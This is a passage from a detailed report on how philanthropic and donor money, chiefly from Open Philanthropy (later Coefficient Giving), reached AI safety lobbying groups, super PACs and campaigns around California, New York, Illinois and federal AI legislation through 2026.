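The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, has a separate lobbying arm called the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The grant records are consistent with reports that neither had Open Philanthropy's support after 2023, but don't prove them. Neither organisation is among the recipients of the larger policy grants traced from 2023 to spring 2025. The lobbying arm is also absent from the AI grants in the Open Philanthropy Action Fund's tax return for 2024. The grants named there cover almost all of that fund's giving to US organisations, so a direct grant from it in 2024 is very unlikely.

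The Center also does technical research, which would fall under a different team's budget, and another donor could have given to either organisation on Open Philanthropy's advice. There is no published refusal, so outsiders can't tell whether the funder rejected an application or never received one. Muehlhauser is unlikely to say, since he chose not to comment on specific groups in one forum thread about hiring and grantees, where he posted as lukeprog.

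The evidence that the funder refuses to support campaigns to pause AI is also limited. Elmore says it refused her group, PauseAI US, but only one organisation has made this accusation, and the funder has published no rule against such campaigns. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) called grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the field, both as charities and as 501(c)(4)s. Gates had founded such a group, and most of the organisations in the post wrote their own descriptions. The shortage may well be real, but it reflects the decisions of all donors, many of whom have their own reasons to avoid protest movements.

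### Public First and the 2026 elections

Election spending is the most direct political work a donor can fund. By mid-October 2026, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million supporting candidates of both parties, according to Curi (2026) in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Much of this spending was a response to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supported candidates who opposed strict AI regulation. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others.

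Its main opponent was Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that advocates for AI safety and transparency. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is one of its leaders. The group works with three super PACs: the bipartisan Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Public First Action had raised over $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Citation Needed, which tracks political money, counts 205 expenditures by the super PACs, totaling $23.3 million.

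Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who favoured AI regulation and lost his Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). That leaves about $13 million from the safety side, more than Open Philanthropy's largest traced policy research grant of 2025.

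Bores's defeat is only one race, so it is weak evidence about election spending. The winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed aggressive federal regulation of AI companies, and Hashim and Irwin thought Leading the Future had gained little from the race. They also reported that Public First had given another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety in California, and that two newer safety groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, had joined in. Still, a funder worried about waste could reasonably prefer think tanks after the Bores race.

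### Who paid, and who won't say

Super PACs have to name their donors. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists these contributions to the Public First super PAC up to 30 September 2026:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six people at Anthropic, including Dario Amodei ($1 million) | $3.15 million |
| Public First Action | $1 million |
| Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley | $500,000 |
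| One person at Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Two small donors | $5,150 |
| Total | $4.91 million |

The list accounts for everything the super PAC had raised. About 80% of the money from individuals came from people who work at Anthropic.

Public First Action does not have to name its donors, and it can pass money to the super PACs. In April 2026 it had $50 million on hand, and its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic had prohibited the use of its gift to influence federal elections, so any money that Public First Action sent to super PACs had to come from other donors.

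Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had already taken this route by April. Public First Action gave one of the affiliated super PACs nearly $10 million more in the next quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Another $2 million went to Latino Victory Fund, an outside super PAC, to support Manny Rutinel, a House candidate in Colorado. Neither group disclosed this before he won, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. These transfers total about $17 million from people voters can't identify.

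Transformer found this ironic in a group whose top policy issue is accountability and transparency. Leading the Future names all its donors, although it also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that does not. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Cohen told Transformer that the arrangement seemed "pretty standard". It is common in Washington, which is a fair defence against the charge of unusual secrecy but a weak one for a group that accuses its opponents of trying to buy an election.

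Anthropic's restriction also separates its money from elections less than it seems to. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* explains that people usually take the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s political work to mean less than half of its spending. If the group spends Anthropic's $20 million on public education, it can spend nearly $20 million of other people's money on elections and stay under half. The gift can therefore allow the group to buy more election advertisements, even though it doesn't pay for them directly.

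### Whether Coefficient Giving or its donors took part

The public record does not show that Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures or Moskovitz personally paid for any of this election work. None of them is among the donors to the Public First super PAC. Curi mentioned Coefficient Giving only as a longtime funder of AI safety groups. Hashim and Irwin did not name any of the three among the election donors.

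Some donors have links to the funder. Amodei is Karnofsky's brother-in-law, and Aryan Bhatt, one of the researchers Curi cites as donors, is at Redwood Research, a large Coefficient Giving grantee. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees were also giving directly to campaigns at an unusual rate. These gifts came from individuals and don't show what the funder wanted.

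The record doesn't rule out a gift to Public First Action itself. Good Ventures is not allowed to support candidates, but the Coefficient Giving Action Fund can do some election work and Moskovitz can give his own money. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz is known to have ruled out such a gift.

If the Action Fund gave in 2026, its tax return should list the recipient, but probably not before late 2027. A personal gift from Moskovitz to Public First Action might never become public.

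## How grantees adapted and which bills they worked on

Open Philanthropy's money reached groups that lobby on AI legislation, but little of it can be traced to campaigns for the state laws that now bind AI developers. The clearest link is at the federal level, where Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined the opposition to bills that would have overridden those state laws. The groups that sponsored California's two main AI safety bills mostly had no known grant from Open Philanthropy. Of these groups, the Secure AI Project is the most likely to have received a grant that isn't public, because it doesn't disclose its donors and has two former Open Philanthropy employees in senior jobs.

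Few grantees switched from research to campaigning. Before the main advocacy grants arrived, most of those that lobby had already chosen a legal form that allowed it.

### Two organisations side by side

A group that wants to do research and also lobby without limit often sets up two organisations, a charity and a 501(c)(4). ARI and the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI) are one such pair. The think tank Institute for Progress and its political arm, IFP Action, are another.

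| | The charity (CRI, Institute for Progress) | The 501(c)(4) (ARI, IFP Action) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish research and teach officials | Yes | Yes |
| Lobby for a named bill | Within limits | Without limit |
| Support candidates | No | Yes, if elections are not its main activity |
| Offer donors a charitable deduction | Yes | No |
| Take general support from the Good Ventures Foundation | Yes | No |

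The Center for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* describes how the first pair divides the work. ARI lobbies for specific legislative proposals and does political work, while CRI keeps to research, issue promotion and teaching. The two may share resources under a formal agreement, but each must spend its donations on its own activities. For instance, a CRI analyst could write a study of accident reporting and brief Senate staff on it, and an ARI lobbyist could then ask the same staff to support a bill requiring such reports.

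CRI could legally do some of that lobbying itself. Its Open Philanthropy grant provided $1.5 million a year, and a charity that spends that much annually may spend up to $225,000 of it on lobbying under the numerical test. CRI apparently prefers to leave the lobbying to ARI, which simplifies the accounts and lets CRI present itself as an educator.

CRI also seems to be newer than ARI. It says donations may be deductible once the tax authority approves, whereas ARI was already raising money in 2023. If so, ARI started as a lobbying group and then added a charity for research and teaching, the reverse of what critics might expect. By June 2026 it also had a political action committee, according to the federal election filing of ARI PAC (2026).

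### IFP Action's unspent money

IFP Action is a good reason not to count a grant to a lobbying arm as money spent on lobbying. According to Siviq, a website that reproduces nonprofits' tax filings, IFP Action received $1,541,660 in contributions in 2023, exactly the sum of the Open Philanthropy Action Fund's two grants to it that year. The fund therefore appears to have been IFP Action's only contributor in 2023.

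IFP Action's expenses were $212,136 in 2023 and $180,929 in 2024, together only about a quarter of the grants. At the end of 2024 it still had $1.2 million after debts, enough to last more than six years at that year's rate of spending. Most of its assets were in money market funds.

IFP Action's largest expense in 2024 was $107,500 for government relations. It had no employees of its own and shared staff and offices with the Institute for Progress. The think tank spent about $3.6 million that year, according to Siviq, so its political arm accounted for about 5% of their combined spending. A charity of that size can choose a lobbying limit of about $330,000, three times what IFP Action spent on government relations, so the Institute for Progress could probably have done the same work without a 501(c)(4). It may have wanted room to expand its lobbying, or a separate fund it could spend quickly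 in response to a bill.

It's also unclear how much of the lobbying concerned AI. Congress.wiki, which summarises federal lobbying records, lists a firm that represented IFP Action on high-skilled immigration and tax rules, with no amounts disclosed. Immigration law matters to AI because many researchers come from abroad, but it doesn't require developers to test their models. IFP Action may have done AI lobbying that this registration doesn't cover, but its visible work looks very unlike a campaign for binding AI safety law.

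Caleb Watney, who now runs the funder's US AI policy grants, was co-chief executive of both IFP and IFP Action. He worked about five hours a week for IFP Action, unpaid. The group received an advocacy grant and kept most of the money in reserve. That experience might make him usefully sceptical of large lobbying budgets when he chooses the next advocacy grants.

### What ARI and Encode reported

ARI lobbies on a much larger scale. For the third quarter of 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses and listed two lobbyists, who lobbied both houses of Congress. Douglass Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Satya Thallam had worked at the White House budget office and as chief economist of a Senate committee. Hiring people with this experience is one way to address the funder's worry about "political aptitudes", which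 had counted against the Center for AI Policy.

The only legislation ARI named in its report that quarter was the 2025 spending bill for the Commerce Department and some other agencies. The government's AI testing body is part of the Commerce Department. The rest of the report described the subject as the responsible governance of AI. A spending bill is specific legislation, so ARI was lobbying in the full sense, but funding the testing body doesn't impose a duty on any company.

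Legis1, a political data company, puts ARI's lobbying since April 2024 at $2.81 million. It also lists $980,000 for three outside firms, and ARI hired a fourth in January 2026. An organisation's own lobbying report normally includes what it pays outside firms, so Legis1 may have counted those payments twice. If so, the real total is about $1.83 million, or a little over $1 million a year over the seven quarters to the end of 2025, compared with $1.6 million a year if the $2.81 million total is right.

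Either way, ARI was spending on lobbying at a rate close to the $1.5 million a year it received from Open Philanthropy. Nobody can trace the grant to particular expenses, because it was for general support and ARI had other donors. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that Open Philanthropy was paying for lobbying, which it was free to do because the money came from the Action Fund.

Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 as a student activist, spends less on lobbying but discloses more about it. Encode AI (2025) reported spending $50,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and named the provisions it cared about, including the override of state AI laws in H.R. 1, the Republican tax and spending bill, and a proposal to make some Pentagon suppliers adopt policies to reduce the risk of weapons of mass destruction. Congress.wiki lists three more filings, totaling $90,000, that involve an outside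 firm. Encode has the most specific federal record of lobbying on AI safety, but no known grant from Open Philanthropy.

The companies spend more than either. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Anthropic spent $3.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Anthropic spent another $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. That is about as much as ARI spent in a year, by the higher estimate. Anthropic has supported some safety laws, so not all of its money goes toward opposing safety advocates.

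### The state bills

In California, a bill's "author" is the legislator who introduces it, and a "sponsor" can be an outside group that proposes it and leads the campaign for it. Senator Scott Wiener authored both SB 1047 and SB 53.

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and pay for yearly outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, even those used for harmless things, while smaller models might be just as dangerous.

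SB 53 requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblower protections. The bill doesn't impose a general duty to prevent a catastrophe or require audits. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI had urged Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements instead.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers,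 starting in 2028.

| Measure | Main duty or effect | Outcome | Known sponsors and supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, audits and a means of shutdown for the costliest models | Vetoed, September 2024 | Wiener; Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action, Encode |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 | Wiener; Encode, Secure AI Project, the California arm of Economic Security Project Action |
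| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 | Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes; groups' roles not established |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 | Not established |
| Override of state AI laws in H.R. 1 | Would have stopped states enforcing many AI laws | Senate removed it, July 2025 | For: Senator Ted Cruz. Against: Encode, ARI |
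| Override in the annual defence bill | Would have overridden state AI laws | Left out, December 2025 | For: the Trump administration. Against: groups' roles not established |

The laws that passed are mostly about disclosure. They resemble the incident reports and safety tests on Muehlhauser's 2023 list much more than the licences for frontier models on the same list. They suit a funder that worries about doing harm with a badly designed law, but that doesn't mean Open Philanthropy paid for them.

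### Which campaigners had the funder's money

| Group | Work on these measures | Open Philanthropy money |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Opposed the override of state laws | Yes |
| CRI | Research and teaching only | Yes |
| IFP Action | None traced | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsored SB 1047 | None traced; its sister charity had grants up to 2023 |
| Encode | Sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53; opposed the override | None traced |
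| Secure AI Project | Sponsored SB 53; lobbies in other states | Unknown |
| Economic Security Project Action | Sponsored SB 1047, and SB 53 through its California arm | Unknown |

The Action Fund's 2024 tax return lists no AI grants to any of the four groups that sponsored the California bills. That return covers the year of SB 1047, so Open Philanthropy probably did not use the fund to pay that bill's sponsors directly while they were fighting for it. An earlier grant to the Center for AI Safety could have helped indirectly by building up the organisation, which later created a lobbying arm. The charity could also have lobbied a little itself.

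Funding is harder to trace for SB 53 because the most important campaign year was 2025, for which there is no comparable list of grants, and the Secure AI Project's backers are not public. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and its policy director also used to work there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). Former colleagues often agree about policy, and funders often trust people they have employed, but neither point is evidence of a payment. Coefficient Giving or the Secure AI Project could settle the question by saying whether there was one.

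More is known about Encode's funding. In 2023 Revanur said that it came mainly from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay, and the Washington Examiner found that grantmakers linked to Omidyar were still giving. Encode was one of the most active groups in these fights, so its growth on mainly Omidyar's money is evidence against the claim that Coefficient Giving controls the whole campaign for AI safety laws.

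### Lobbying in Republican states

In early 2026, Encode and the Secure AI Project took bills much like SB 53 to Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. All three bills would require AI companies to publish safety plans. The Washington Examiner, in an article critical of both groups, found that they registered lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other and hired the same law firm. Together they spent nearly $50,000 there between January and mid-March, a large sum for lobbying in one state, though very small by Washington's standards.

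A Republican introduced the Nebraska bill on 15 January, soon after the lobbyists registered. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who introduced a bill days later. Encode also commissioned a poll that found support for the bill, then cited the result in mass text messages asking voters to press their representatives. Such messages are grassroots lobbying in the strict sense, and a charity could do only a little of it. In Tennessee, the two groups run a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

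The timing shows coordination, but not who had the idea. A lobbyist might have handed a willing legislator a draft, or a legislator who had already decided to act might equally have asked for help. The Secure AI Project's spokesman said that much of the interest came to it from elected officials. The campaign gift doesn't settle the question, because groups commonly give money to politicians who already agree with them. Early drafts and emails from the legislators' offices would be much better evidence than the registration dates.

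### Stopping Congress from overriding the states

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, a power called preemption. Whether to preempt state AI laws became the largest federal fight over AI in 2025.

House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws into H.R. 1. Under the Senate version, a state that wanted money for digital infrastructure would have to hold off on AI rules. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill, but in December *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reported that the final text did not preempt state AI laws.

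Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (January 2026) made a serious argument for temporary federal preemption to protect small firms. It argued that state AI rules are often vague and inconsistent, and that large companies can absorb the costs while start-ups can't. State laws are a patchwork, since Legis1 counts 38 states that enacted AI laws in 2025 alone. But the argument is stronger against broad rules on everyone who uses AI than against RAISE, whose revenue threshold exempts nearly every start-up. A federal law could override the broad rules and keep the narrow ones, or set a national standard as strong as the state laws it replaced. Much of the dispute is about whether Congress would set such a standard.

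ARI lobbied on H.R. 1, according to Legis1, and Encode disclosed work on the bill's preemption provisions. Both later backed a petition against a similar bill that would ban state AI laws. Encode announced that a coalition was asking Massachusetts voters to urge Representative Lori Trahan not to cosponsor the ban, and that more than 3,800 had signed. This is the clearest case of a known Open Philanthropy grantee campaigning openly over specific AI legislation.

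The White House tried again in 2026, sending Congress a four-page framework for a federal AI law. Axios thought congressional Republicans would struggle to fit all of it into one bipartisan bill, and called the removal of state AI laws "a distant goal".

Defending state laws against preemption suits ARI's donors in one respect. Supporters only have to think that the 50 states should be allowed to keep trying different rules, whereas a campaign for a new licence has to persuade people that one design is right. A person as unsure about regulation as Muehlhauser was in 2020 could oppose preemption on those grounds. The coalition still risks doing some harm, because it also protects bad state laws.

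### Finding other donors

Opponents can easily dismiss a group that depends heavily on Good Ventures as the project of one Democratic billionaire. Coefficient Giving therefore usually advises other donors on separate gifts instead of pooling everyone's money, and it has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts one for one.

The matching can also happen without a formal offer. Suppose a group will take no more than a share *s* of its income from Good Ventures. Each dollar from another donor then lets it accept *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars from Good Ventures, which is $1 if the limit is half and 50 cents if it is a third. Losing a donor has the opposite effect. If the limit is half and a group gets $1 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from other donors, the withdrawal of $300,000 by another donor would reduce its income by $600,000, because it would also have to give up $300,000 from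 Good Ventures.

ARI is a useful test of whether anyone follows such a rule. LucidoData's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd* lists its revenue as $502,000 in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024, though these figures deserve a little caution because the page clearly omits expenses. The Action Fund recorded its grant of just under $3 million in 2024. If ARI did the same, the funder supplied about 57% of its income that year. If we spread the grant over the two years it was meant to cover and leave the other gifts unchanged, the share falls to about 40%. Open Philanthropy was a very important donor by either measure, but whether it was a majority donor depends on the accounting.

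Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) names Coefficient Giving as a supporter, along with the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and several individuals, including ARI's leader, Brad Carson, and his wife. The list doesn't give amounts, but it is more than a 501(c)(4) has to disclose. In *Support Us*, ARI adds that it takes no money from industry and that its donors have a variety of political views. However, none of the organisations it names is identifiably conservative, and Coefficient Giving thinks a right-of-centre group needs donors who are.

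Having several donors also protects a group less if they all take the same advice. A group with five donors whom Coefficient Giving advises might still lose most of its income if Coefficient Giving's staff form a bad opinion of it.

More independent money seems to be coming. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and is expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Over the same period, Longview Philanthropy's giving is expected to rise from $60 million to $350 million, Macroscopic's from $30 million to $100 million, and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million. Coefficient Giving's share of the four funders' total would fall from 82% to 59%. However, these figures cover all AI safety work, and a donor who favors laboratory research may have no interest in lobbying.

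Donations from Anthropic's founders could change the funding numbers again. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, which would be worth $75 billion at that price, in addition to what its founders have promised. Groups that refuse industry money, such as ARI, will have to decide whether that includes a founder's personal fortune. If ARI decides it does, it may depend on Coefficient Giving for longer. If ARI accepts the money, opponents will find it easy to attack the group whenever it supports a law that Anthropic also likes.

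### Changes of message

Encode changed more than any of the funder's known grantees. It began as Encode Justice, campaigning against the use of an algorithm in bail decisions. It later dropped "Justice" from its name and shifted its focus to the dangers of advanced AI. It now describes its federal lobbying as advocacy for "commonsense, bipartisan" policy. The Washington Examiner reported that Encode had removed an old blog post criticising the federal immigration police, and that it now promotes Republicans who share its goals, such as Senator Marsha Blackburn.

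ARI seems to have chosen its language to appeal to both parties from the start. Its ten principles include regulating according to risk and avoiding regulatory capture, but also "maintaining America's lead". That last principle is awkward for its funder, which launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) partly because it thought Washington already cared too much about staying ahead of rivals. A principle that helps ARI get a hearing in Congress may also strengthen the attitude that the earlier research grants were meant to temper. Advocates often have to make this kind of tradeoff, and it's hard to tell from outside whether ARI gained enough to justify it.

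ARI and Encode also worked on present harms, lobbying on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes websites remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes. The Secure AI Project's spokesman mentioned protecting children before protecting the public from severe harm. The safety groups' work on a present harm that voters care about counts somewhat against the fear that money for catastrophic risks crowds out attention to present ones. The law protects the people in the images even if the groups worked on it partly to win allies.

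### CSET and GovAI stayed with research

CSET is the best evidence that grantees didn't all have to become campaigners to receive funding. It has no sister organization that lobbies, and it remains part of Georgetown University, whose rules on financial conflicts of interest apply to it. CSET's *Funding Policy* also requires employees to disclose outside obligations and interests to their managers, who review the register of these disclosures twice a year and whenever a new project starts. An employee with a conflict may have to disclose it in a report or leave the project.

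These rules suit an organisation whose influence depends on officials of both parties believing its numbers. But they deal only with the interests of the staff, and can't remove the broader worry that a research centre might avoid conclusions its main donor would dislike.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also remained a research and training centre, even though some of its money came from the Action Fund, the same account that paid ARI.

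### Who deserves credit

Encode lobbied for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it would take very strong evidence to show that its lobbying changed the result. Its federal registration took effect on 1 March 2025, after the Senate had already passed the bill, and the House then passed it by 409 votes to 2.

The 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws is less clear, because a lopsided final vote can follow a close fight. Blackburn had been negotiating a compromise with Cruz that would have kept a shorter ban. She abandoned it the day before the vote and offered the amendment that removed the ban. Nearly every other senator then followed, so persuading her might have mattered more than persuading the other 98.

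It is unclear who persuaded Blackburn. She said the provision could let large technology companies go on exploiting children, creators and conservatives. She represents Tennessee, whose musicians had already won a state law against AI imitations of their voices. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups had also objected. Her explanation matches the message Encode and ARI used in 2025, but it matches the concerns of several much more powerful groups equally well. A reasonable guess is that the AI safety groups helped organise opposition that would have existed without them, and had some chance of changing the outcome of such a close negotiation. Their contribution could have been worth a few million dollars, though nobody has shown that it was.

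The defence bill that left state laws alone also omitted the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them. *AI Policy Newsletter* called this another setback for efforts to keep such chips from foreign markets. Muehlhauser had counted chip export controls among the real achievements of AI policy. People who wanted tighter rules therefore succeeded only in blocking a change. That is usually easier in Congress than passing one, which is a reason to discount their victory a little.

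In the states, the best-documented changes to bills came from people other than the sponsors. Wiener amended SB 1047 in August 2024 to meet several of Anthropic's requests, including one to stop the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before they had caused harm. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to put their recommendations on transparency into law. His account is about as strong as evidence from a legislator gets, and it supports the case for research as much as the case for advocacy. The sponsors kept pushing for a bill for a second year, and the experts provided the basis for one that Newsom could sign.

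New York's bill also changed late. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the limit is now $1 million. Opponents clearly thought the law was important, since the super PAC Leading the Future later spent millions against Bores, the law's author. That spending is good evidence that Bores mattered to the law, but weak evidence that any particular advocacy group did.

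Coefficient Giving made a stronger claim for one of its own grantees when it hired Watney, praising the Institute for Progress for an "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", meaning results that would not have happened otherwise. The announcement gave no example. The funder may well have good private evidence, such as conversations with officials who changed a rule after reading the think tank's work, but it was also introducing a new executive. If the claim is true, IFP Action's accounts suggest that very little of the impact came from paid lobbying.

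The petition to Trahan would be easier to check than any of these, because it asked one legislator for one decision. If she had planned to cosponsor the ban and then declined, her staff would know whether the 3,800 signatures influenced her decision. The petition was open to voters across Massachusetts, and her staff would also know whether the signers lived in her district.
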